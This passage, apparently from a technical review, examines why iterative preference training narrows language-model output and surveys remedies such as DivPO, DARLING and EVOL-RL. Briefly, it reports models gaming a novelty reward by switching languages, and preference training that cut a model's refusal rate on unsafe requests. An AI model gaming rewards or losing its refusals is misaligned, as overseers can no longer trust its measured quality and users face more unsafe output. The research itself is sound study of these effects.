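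Restarting also worked in the seeded-trait experiment, where it prevented almost all growth. Its drawback is that each policy has to relearn earlier improvements, which the loop can pass on only through the reward model and its data.

The gold model supplied new outside judgments in each round, so these rounds were not self-labeled. The design also treats those judgments as correct, so it measures only the errors that the smaller reward models add. Real judges have their own quirks. Zhang and colleagues examined about 50,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, in which preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. If some of that difference reflects bias rather than merit, retraining on fresh human labels would teach the reward model that bias again every round.

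## Causes of collapse other than selection

A model in a training loop can lose diversity even if the labeler's scores are uninformative. A drop in diversity is therefore evidence of selection pressure only to the extent that it exceeds what sampling, the loss function and earlier training would cause on their own.

### Training on unselected outputs

Research on model collapse examines loops in which each new model trains on text from earlier models and outputs are not selected using a reward. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues retrained a language model on its own text this way and saw repeated phrases within ten generations.

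Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the simplest self-training loop is exactly equivalent to genetic drift. The model stores only word frequencies, and each generation replaces the whole corpus with a fresh sample from the model. Each word's frequency stays the same on average, but a word missing from one sample can never return.

Later work disputes the severity of the problem, which depends largely on whether old data are kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) shows for linear models that test error grows with every generation if synthetic data replace the old data, but stays bounded if real and synthetic data accumulate. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. It also constructs cases that violate those assumptions and collapse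 arbitrarily fast. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) derives an exact criterion for collapse when a normal distribution is fitted repeatedly. *Position* (2025) argues that accumulation is more realistic than replacement for text on the web. Iterative preference training is closer to replacement, since each round usually trains only on the latest model's responses. However, small updates to the previous round's model lose variety more slowly than a complete refit would.

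Some very fast collapses may be software artifacts. Liu and Han fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, on 2,100 of its own continuations in each of three generations. When they used the same random seed in every generation, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed only the seed each generation, the share ended at 0.95.

The cause lies in how vLLM, the program that generated the text, picks each token: it draws a random number for every entry in the vocabulary. If a whole batch shares one seed, all prompts get the same draws, so unrelated texts tend to get the same words at the same positions. Fine-tuning makes those words more likely, and repeating the draws in the next generation favors them again. This turns sampling noise into a constant advantage for particular words, so diversity is lost as fast as under selection. Seven models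 fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 this way, but all stayed at or above 0.98 when every request had its own seed. A preference loop that reuses a seed could collapse for the same reason.

Liu and Han's *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reports on eight models retrained for five generations on a shared pool of their own text. None began repeating itself, but all gradually moved toward a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". Neutral drift has no preferred direction, so some bias in sampling, filtering or training probably contributed.

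### Sharpening without a reward

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show how ordinary training settings can create such a bias. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 questions and trained on all of its answers, right or wrong. In theory this should have no systematic effect, because for exact samples from the model the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0.$$

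The probabilities always sum to one, so their sum has no gradient. In practice, the model's token entropy on its own answers fell by 60% in four rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%.

The loop departed from the theory by training on each answer twice and by using top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. When one token has at least 95% of the probability, top-p sampling always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps in the first model and 90% in the last, so the truncation became more severe as the model sharpened.

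| Training setup | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half of the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | About 100% |

The third and fourth rows have the same number of updates, so training less does not fully explain the benefit of a single pass. The last row comes from a single run. Top-p sampling is a kind of truncation selection, with probability as the fitness, but it needs no labeler. A loop that fine-tunes on its winners with the settings in the first row would probably lose much of its entropy even if the labels were meaningless. The figures don't carry over directly to DPO, which also trains on losers.

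Repeated runs can distinguish neutral drift from selection. If a style starts at 30% of the output and has no advantage, drift alone eventually makes it the only style in about 30% of runs, and other styles take over in the rest. Selection favors the same style in nearly every run. Drift also slows as the number of samples grows, and it changes the average reward only randomly, whereas selection on a fixed reward should raise it. Sharpening from top-p sampling is harder to distinguish from selection because it also favors the same likely responses in every run. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the sampling settings and the number of passes while keeping the labeler fixed.

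Selection can also preserve structure that drift would remove. Riis compares a loop that publishes whatever its models generate with one that rewards text whose structure extends beyond the models' short memory. That extra structure disappeared from the first loop but settled at 2.57 bits in the second. The benefit depends on what the selection rule rewards. On a corpus of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that kept only text that was easy to continue made the text more repetitive.

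### The random-label control

The most direct way to separate selection from other causes of collapse is to run the same loop with random labels. The labeler chooses pairs as usual, but a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as preferred. The pairs are kept because the best and worst of eight responses may differ more than two random ones do. The control should start from the same checkpoint, take the same number of training steps and generate its own responses each round. It then has the same sampling noise, repeated passes and loss function as the real loop, but a response's features no longer affect its chance of being preferred. The additional diversity lost in the real loop measures the contribution of selection.

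With a rolling reference, the two possible DPO updates for a pair are equal and opposite at the start of a round, so random labels give an average update of zero. But each pair is labeled only once, and the model can learn that label as if it were a real preference. Training on random labels would therefore still change the model, in directions that differ from run to run.

No published study appears to have run this control on iterative DPO. The closest experiments use reinforcement learning with random rewards, and their results show that the control would not leave entropy unchanged. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, entropy rose when the limit applied to decreases in probability and fell when it applied to increases. *Exploration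 vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes the main effect of clipped training on random rewards as a change in entropy.

The starting model also affects the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on identical responses and random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates, and the two checkpoints ended with different results. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B's performance, but that comparison did not measure diversity.

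*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closer to testing shuffled preferences, though only for one round of fine-tuning. The training gave more weight to human-written responses that people preferred. In 40 control runs, the researchers shuffled those weights among responses to the same prompt. Every control model fit human text worse than a model trained with equal weights, and the model trained on the real preferences fit no worse than any control. Uneven weights therefore worsened fit even when they did not follow people's preferences. This may be drift, because uneven weights make training depend more heavily on fewer examples, as a smaller sample would. However, fit to human text does not measure diversity.

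*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a task that removes only part of the selection. A model had to describe a random person in a fixed format, and every correctly formatted description earned the same reward. Ordinary DPO, with valid descriptions as winners and invalid ones as losers, still reduced diversity among the valid ones. Selection may still explain this if some kinds of person were easier to describe without a formatting error. The loss function is another possible cause.

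### How DPO favors responses that nobody ranked

DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as Pang and colleagues saw, and the lost probability then moves to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this also occurs on test data.

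Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, while "Yes", which was not in the pair, became much more likely. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying its internal state by an output vector for that token, and DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the vectors are (1, 0.2) for "No", (1, −0.2) for "Never" and (−1, 0.5) for "Yes", the difference between the first two is (0, 0.4), because their shared negative meaning cancels. Adding this difference to the state raises the logit of "No" by 0.08 and that of "Yes" by 0.20.

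Displacement can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. The similarity of self-generated pairs could therefore increase displacement, but only up to a point, because the updates for two identical responses cancel.

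The squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland (2025) describe in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explains why the displaced probability can end up on a few responses. A gradient step that lowers one token's logit also raises the other tokens' logits, in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14.9% and 0.1%, and training pushes down the last. One gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to about 69%, 20%, 11% and 0.02%. The most likely token gains about nine percentage points, almost all from the other two tokens, which training did not target, because the rejected token started with only 0.1%.

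In a toy policy with one weight per response, this cannot happen under DPO, because the side effects of raising the winner's weight and lowering the loser's cancel exactly. In a language model they generally don't cancel, because once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, finds that squeezing occurs when the loser is an "easy negative", a response to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but often not enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) connects squeezing with repeated phrases.

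Sampling fresh responses from the current model should limit squeezing, because those responses are seldom extremely unlikely. Squeezing should be weakest at the start of a round and grow as training repeatedly lowers the probability of the same losing responses. If selection is the cause of collapse, winning responses and others like them should gain probability, whereas squeezing should favor the model's most likely continuations, even if they score poorly, and should also appear with random labels. Scoring a new set of responses several times within each round would help distinguish the two causes.

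### Collapse onto a single token

Preference training can ruin a model's output while its ranking accuracy keeps improving. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe their consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the trained model put the right response first 99.5% of the time. But within 504 steps, 89% of the probability training had taken from other tokens went to the fragment "textt", and 96% of generated samples degenerated.

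Of 17 families of base models given the same training, 14 collapsed within six times the original training length. Twelve of these concentrated on a single token. In the other two, most samples cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash".

Li and colleagues trace the collapse to a common-mode offset, a shift in the model's final internal state that is nearly the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected responses. Moving probability to an irrelevant token lowers the scores of rejected responses, which the loss rewards. It lowers the scores of preferred responses almost as much, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two. In four collapsing runs, the shift reduced both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. (A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) Because the shift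 is nearly the same everywhere, it favors the same tokens everywhere. Once one of those tokens becomes more likely than the model's usual first choice, it can dominate the output.

Interventions support this explanation. Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's logits reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 new prompts.

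Standard DPO did not collapse in these experiments, even with three times the training. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how large the gap between chosen and rejected responses must be before each loss's gradient nearly vanishes. The loss in their main experiments averages log probabilities over tokens, with $\beta = 0.12$, so its gradient nearly vanishes at a gap of about $5/\beta$, or 42 nats per token. DPO sums log probabilities over the whole response, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens, its gradient nearly vanishes at $5/(0.1 \times 182)$, or about 0.3 nats per token. Adding a reference model to the averaged loss did not prevent collapse.

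The experiments trained on fixed data, without fresh responses each round. If the reference model were updated every round, DPO would push for a further change each time, so five rounds could add up to about 1.4 nats per token, still far below 42. SimPO, a related method that averages over tokens and pushes for 2.4 nats, did cause collapse when Li and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters for three times the usual training length. Many rounds of DPO, or a version of it that averages over tokens, might therefore risk collapse, but nobody has tested this.

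The timing of such a collapse is weak evidence of its cause, because tournaments can also produce a sudden drop in diversity after several rounds with little change. The content of the responses is better evidence. Selection can only favor responses that the model has sampled, and "textt" was far down the original model's list of likely tokens. Selection by the labeler is therefore a poor explanation when an almost unused token suddenly appears in answers to unrelated prompts.

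### A preference for familiar text

The labels themselves can favor common responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer in which both responses had the same rating for correctness, and checked whether raters found the more typical one more helpful. As a measure of typicality, they used a response's average log probability per token under a base model, one without post-training. They modeled the reward as

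$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \text{noise}$$

and estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Inserting this reward into the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good responses, any positive $\alpha$ makes the common ones more common. If two jokes are equally funny and the reference model produces them in a 60 to 40 split, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 changes the split to about 65 to 35 when $\beta$ is 1 and 94 to 6 when $\beta$ is 0.1. These figures are illustrative, because the estimate of $\alpha$ uses per-token averages and the formula uses whole responses.

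A preference for typical outputs could explain collapse without the selection rule being the cause, but it still acts through selection. Typicality is a trait in the sense of the breeder's equation because it contributes to the score and the next model can inherit it. Favoring typicality narrows output more directly than favoring length does, because the favored trait is high probability. The formula describes proportional selection with exponential fitness, so replacing a rank-based rule with a proportional one would not remove the problem.

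Repeated rounds should strengthen the effect. If a fixed reward model favors outputs typical of the initial model, $t$ ideal rounds with a rolling reference raise the exponent to $1 + t\alpha/\beta$. If the labeler instead favors outputs typical of the current model, the exponent becomes $(1+\alpha/\beta)^t$. With $\alpha/\beta$ at 0.57, the exponent after five rounds is about 3.9 in the first case and 9.5 in the second. But the bias was measured in human raters. A reward model trained on their judgments may learn it, while a model acting as judge could have a weaker or stronger bias.

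Training on random labels isolates drift, but it can't measure the effect of typicality bias separately because it removes all selection. A better test would be to subtract the estimated typicality term from the reward and rerun the loop. If typicality bias were the main cause, equally good responses would then stay closer to their original proportions.

A different prompt can recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Preference training had therefore made many alternatives unlikely under the usual prompt without removing them from the model.

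### Narrowing before preference training

Supervised fine-tuning on example responses usually comes before preference training and can by itself make a model's outputs less varied. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories, then labeled each story for features such as location and genre. The variety of stories increased with model size for base models but generally decreased with size for instruction-tuned ones. The released instruction-tuned models had also had other training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

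Springer and colleagues' own fine-tuning runs are better evidence. A model's stories became less varied as it fitted the example responses more closely and as it trained on more of them. They conclude that the model copies the examples' narrow range of content along with the intended style. They then trained models to plan a response's content before writing it, and fine-tuned only the writing. On stories, this closed roughly 85% of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base version, so fine-tuning on the content had caused most of that model's loss of diversity on stories.

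Fine-tuning can also make a model's responses more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two responses to the same prompt match for models and for people. On three social surveys, answers from three of four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratio close to 1. On programming problems, some models were initially more varied than people. Fine-tuning made these models less varied and others more varied, bringing both closer to the human level.

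The two results agree if a model's diversity after fine-tuning mainly reflects the diversity of the fine-tuning data. Karouzos and colleagues offer further support from Olmo 3, whose Instruct version was fine-tuned from the Think version. The Think version had already lost diversity, and fine-tuning on broader examples restored a median of 40% of the loss.

Skobelev and colleagues' analysis also shows how drift enters. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token and $q$ the fitted one, which varies with the training sample. If $q$ is correct on average, then

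$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_a q(a)^2\Bigr] = \sum_a p(a)^2 + \sum_a \mathrm{Var}\bigl(q(a)\bigr).$$

Random error in fitting can only raise the average chance that two tokens drawn from the fitted model match, so even an unbiased fit is slightly less diverse than its data on average. A loop that trains on its own output loses diversity this way every round. Bias in the fit can increase or reduce this loss of diversity.

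Studies differ on which stage of training reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, whereas most of the loss in Olmo 3 came before DPO. Different example data could explain these results. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

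Narrowing caused by earlier fine-tuning should be visible before the first preference round and should not grow afterward, while selection should keep reducing diversity as long as the outputs' scores differ. The two stages interact, because fine-tuning leaves less variety for selection to remove. To separate their effects, a study could run the same preference loop from two checkpoints, one fine-tuned on narrow examples and the other on broad ones. If fine-tuning causes most of the narrowing, the broadly tuned model should stay more diverse throughout. Strong selection should shrink the gap between the models, with most of the loss in the broadly tuned one.

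## Experiments that change which responses are selected

If selection pressure makes a training loop lose variety, weaker pressure should preserve some of that variety and measurably lower the reward. Most remedies that researchers have tested also give responses a bonus for being rare. A large enough bonus will increase variety whether the original loss came from selection, drift or narrow fine-tuning, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. Weaker selection usually can't make a model much more varied than it was at the start, so when a remedy does, the bonus must be responsible.

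### How evolutionary algorithms protect rare candidates

Fitness sharing makes similar candidates split their fitness. It divides each candidate's fitness $f_i$ by a count of its neighbors:

$$f'_i = \frac{f_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \sum_j s(d_{ij}).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two candidates, and $s$ falls from 1 for identical candidates to 0 beyond a chosen distance.

In the earlier example, three types of response have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. If only responses of the same type count as neighbors, proportional selection on the shared fitness gives each type a share proportional to its reward: 41.7%, 37.5% and 20.8%. It reaches these shares in one round from any starting mix that includes all three types, and they don't change afterward. With two types whose rewards were 0.7 and 0.3, the split would stay at 70 to 30, which is what Xiao and colleagues wanted and ordinary training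 could not produce. The shares still depend on the zero point of the reward, so adding 10 to every reward in the three-type example would make them almost equal.

Fitness sharing works less smoothly with rank-based selection. If the three types start at 20%, 50% and 30%, binary tournaments on shared fitness take the second type from 50% to 55%, then to 30%, then back to 51%. Each correction overshoots because the outcome of a tournament depends on which type is too rare but not on the size of the shortfall.

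Crowding instead changes which existing candidate a new one replaces. In the basic version, the new candidate replaces the most similar one, so a poem about rivers competes mainly with other poems about rivers. Sharing and crowding both need a measure of similarity suited to the problem, as Hutter notes in *Fitness Uniform Selection to Preserve Genetic Diversity*, and for text that measure is another source of error.

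Hutter's alternative, fitness uniform selection, needs only the fitness values. It picks a number at random between the lowest and highest fitness in the population, then selects the candidate whose fitness is closest to that number. If nine candidates have a reward of 0.5 and one has 1.0, the better candidate gets half of the selections. Each fitness level receives the same expected number of selections however many candidates it has, so no level can take over the population. Adding a constant to every reward or rescaling them all doesn't affect the rule, unlike proportional selection, but the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards do, unlike in ranking.

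Hutter illustrates the benefit of fitness uniform selection with a search for a candidate that has two rare features. A candidate with both has the highest fitness, but one with only one feature is less fit than one with neither. Standard selection discards the candidates with one feature and does no better than random search. If each feature has a probability of 1%, fitness uniform selection takes 400 to 500 candidates, compared with about 10,000 for random search.

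The drawback is serious for a language model. If nine responses have a reward of 1.0 and one has 0.5, the same rule spends half of its selections on the bad response. Hutter accepts a low average fitness because a search needs only one excellent candidate, but users of a language model usually see a typical response. The rule also does not directly protect variety among equally good responses, which can still drift.

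*Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the trade-off outside preference training. The researchers searched for the best way to distribute numerical precision across a model's parts. Over 30 generations of tournaments, the average number of differences between two candidates fell from 70.8 to 14.8, while the loss (lower is better) fell from 3.774 to 3.739. A policy called Alternis kept the average number of differences at 30.2 but lowered the loss only to 3.768. The researchers caution that the experiment doesn't isolate selection pressure as the cause.

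### Choosing different training pairs

Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the preference pair is selected. It scores a pool of responses and forms a top set and a bottom set, which contain every response whose reward is within a chosen percentage $\rho$ of the reward range from the highest and lowest reward, respectively. The winner is the most unusual response in the top set, and the loser is the most typical one in the bottom set. A response counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model judges it to be unusual. When $\rho$ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses.

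With the threshold, a tiny lead in reward no longer decides the winner. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and $\rho$ at 30%, the first two types both qualify, and the rarer one wins. Once it becomes the more common of the two, the other starts winning.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the task of describing a random person, it measured diversity as the average of three ratios: the numbers of distinct names, cities and occupations, each divided by the number of valid descriptions.

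| Training | Distinct values | Valid descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on a fixed set of samples | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO on fresh samples at every step | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO on a fixed set, by word frequency | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO on fresh samples, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The small drop in diversity under DPO with fixed samples may come from how diversity was counted. The untrained model gave only about 4,550 valid descriptions out of 10,000, and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. The loss with fresh samples was real, because the model produced fewer distinct values in total even though it gave more than twice as many valid descriptions. DivPO more than doubled the untrained model's diversity, so its gain must come from rewarding rarity. When both descriptions in a pair were valid, only their rarity decided the winner.

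A writing task gives better evidence about the drawback. The models listed five keywords for a story title, and the untrained Llama model turned each list into a paragraph. The table shows the average score from a reward model and the number of distinct words across 16 stories with the same title.

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
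| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 1% | 709 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

As $\rho$ increased, variety rose and reward fell at almost every step, as the selection account predicts. With $\rho$ at 10%, the stories kept a little over half of DPO's gain in reward and recovered about half of the lost variety. From 20% on, their reward was lower than that of stories written from the untrained model's keywords. The trade-off was better for the keywords themselves. With $\rho$ at 30%, they were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4% lower but still well above the untrained model's. At any level of reward, DivPO's keywords were at least as varied as those from DPO with a different penalty strength.

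Raising $\rho$ weakens selection for reward, because the winner no longer has to be the best response, and strengthens selection for rarity, because there are more responses to choose from. A control that picked winners and losers at random within the two sets would isolate the effect of weaker selection for reward.

DIVE applies a similar idea to six rounds of training on math problems, using answer keys to separate correct from incorrect solutions. It adds solutions from all earlier rounds to the pool and discards outliers. It then picks up to five pairs per problem, at each step adding the solution that most increases the variety of those already picked. *DIVE* reports these results for Mistral-7B on grade-school problems, with each version at its best round.

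| Version | Distinct n-grams, 10 samples | Accuracy, 10 samples | Distinct n-grams, 50 samples | Accuracy, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 0.345 | 70.4% | 0.309 | 71.8% |
| Older solutions added | 0.350 | 70.7% | 0.348 | 71.6% |
| Varied solutions chosen | 0.388 | 70.3% | 0.440 | 71.6% |
| Both | 0.397 | 70.7% | 0.448 | 72.2% |

The n-gram scores are for correct solutions. Choosing varied pairs did not clearly reduce accuracy, which suggests that the ordinary loop was losing variety unnecessarily. The extra variety did not always help, though. On harder competition problems, with 50 samples per problem, the full method raised the n-gram score from 0.612 to 0.692, but the share of problems solved at least once fell from 60.6% to 58.6%.

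Keeping older solutions also preserved more variety than adding new samples to reach the same pool size, and it required 60 samples per problem instead of 210. This fits the idea that variants lost early, whether through selection or drift, are hard to recover by sampling. Temporal Self-Rewarding also reuses older responses, but only as the rejected responses in preference pairs.

Selection for correctness does not easily explain why variety among correct solutions fell more on the easiest problems than on the hardest. It fell by 43.8% on problems the model got right at least 80% of the time, and by 19.7% on those it got right less than 20% of the time. Correctness varies about equally little at both extremes, so selection for it should be about equally weak. Something else, such as repeated training on many similar correct solutions, probably contributed to the larger loss on easy problems.

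### Rewarding novelty in reinforcement learning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, which multiplies each response's reward by a diversity score. A trained classifier groups responses that mean the same thing. If $m$ of a prompt's $n$ responses belong to the same group, each has a diversity score of $(n-m)/(n-1)$, which is 1 for a response unlike all the others and 0 if all are alike.

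The method resembles fitness sharing but is milder. With many samples, the product of reward and diversity approaches $r(1-p)$, where $r$ is a type's reward and $p$ its share of the output. Ideal training settles where this product is equal for all remaining types. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the shares are 51%, 46% and 3%, so the two good types stay almost equally common and the poor one nearly disappears. As in proportional selection, the zero point of the reward matters, because higher diversity lowers the product when the reward is negative.

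Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight responses per prompt. They measured quality by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They measured variety on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, by the average number of responses per prompt that were distinct in meaning.

| Training | Win rate | Different responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
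| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DivPO showed the expected trade-off relative to GRPO, but DARLING improved both measures. DARLING's result is compatible with the selection account, because selection improves a population only while useful variation remains, and a bonus that preserves variation can let improvement continue. But the account doesn't predict when the benefit will exceed the loss. On difficult prompts from Arena-Hard, DARLING scored slightly lower than GRPO (31.1% versus 33.9%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

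A novelty measure is also a labeler, and training can amplify its errors. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, models often earned the bonus on math problems by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. Average accuracy on four competitions was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% under GRPO. When a classifier of mathematical meaning measured novelty instead, accuracy was 26.9%.

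EVOL-RL, introduced by Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, applies evolutionary ideas to training with majority votes. They use the term "selection-induced diversity collapse" for the narrowing they see under TTRL. A valid response earns between 0.5 and 1 if it gives the majority answer and between −1 and −0.5 if it doesn't. Within each range, the reward depends on how much the response's reasoning differs from that of other responses, so novelty never outweighs the vote. The method also includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on increases in probability.

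When all responses agree, TTRL gives them equal rewards, so training on that problem stops. EVOL-RL still spreads their rewards from 0.5 to 1 according to novelty, however slight the differences, so training continues to favor new lines of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the problems in MATH-500 without their answers. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, TTRL left pass@1 at the untrained model's 10.0% and lowered pass@16 from 32.4% to 28.0%. EVOL-RL raised pass@1 to 19.0% and pass@16 to 43.2%. Removing the novelty reward but keeping the entropy bonus cut pass@16 to 27.0%. When they trained on AIME24 and tested on AIME25, removing the entropy bonus lowered pass@16 more than removing the novelty reward did. Pass@16 was 42.0% with the full method, 37.4% without the novelty reward and 27.8% without the entropy bonus. With so few problems, differences of a few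 points are weak evidence.

Among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL between steps 40 and 105, but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The fall under TTRL is consistent with selection by majority, which should eliminate correct minority answers. The rise under EVOL-RL also shows that the model could still produce the missing answers. Entropy fell sharply at first under both methods, then rose again under EVOL-RL.

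However, the remedy also works without a flawed labeler. When Zhou and colleagues added the same three components to GRPO with answer keys, pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on AIME24 and 9.0 on AIME25. The benefit could therefore come from any well-designed diversity bonus. Hwang and Hwang's experiments test the feedback in majority voting more specifically, because their theory predicted how large a bonus would prevent collapse.

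### Several modes or several models

A training method can also produce variety by assigning different kinds of response to separate roles. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model under six short instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". All six roles answer the same prompt, and each response earns a quality reward plus a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five roles' responses. A response gets the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on five responses from the untrained model.

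On open-ended requests, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's responses from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2%. In the same tests, DARLING gave a distance of about 0.2 and an accuracy of 57.9% or 62.7%, depending on the training prompts, so it did not improve both diversity and quality as it had on Llama. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the distance on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

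The ablations separate the effect of selecting for quality from the effect of the diversity reward better than the main results do. A version trained only on the quality reward was less varied than the untrained model with the same role instructions, so selecting for quality narrowed the output even though the six role prompts invited different answers. A version trained only on the diversity reward was the most varied, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

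MoDA's variety comes largely from the six instructions. A user who omits them gets the model's standard behavior, so the high distances do not show that the model spreads probability widely across responses to a single prompt. The design is more like dividing a population into niches than weakening the selection on it.

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) goes further and keeps many models. It evolved 32 adapters for 50 generations. Each adapter is a small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen Mistral-7B model. The method scored adapters on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Selection favored adapters that no other adapter beat on all three scores, and among these it favored those with unusual combinations of scores. A separate archive kept the best adapter found in each region of the space of possible scores.

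Variety was measured by coverage, the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeded 60%. Median coverage was 82.5% for EvoPref and 67.1% for DPO. Coverage fell to 71.2% without the archive and to 70.0% without the preference for unusual scores. The comparison with DPO is between an archive of more than 100 adapters and a single model. If coverage credits a cluster whenever any adapter handles it, the archive has an advantage even without selection.

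The paper also derives a formula that supposedly predicts coverage of about 80%, close to the experimental result. With the paper's values, the formula gives only 33%, so the claimed match does not support the theory.

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a later doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), reports a different experiment under the same name. That experiment used Llama-3-8B, 200 generations and two objectives, and measured coverage on a grid of 75 kinds of behavior.

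| Method | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7% | 0.88 |
| 28 DPO models with different random seeds | 54.3% | 0.86 |
| Group DPO | 68.4% | 0.84 |
| EvoPref, 28 adapters | 81.7% | 0.83 |

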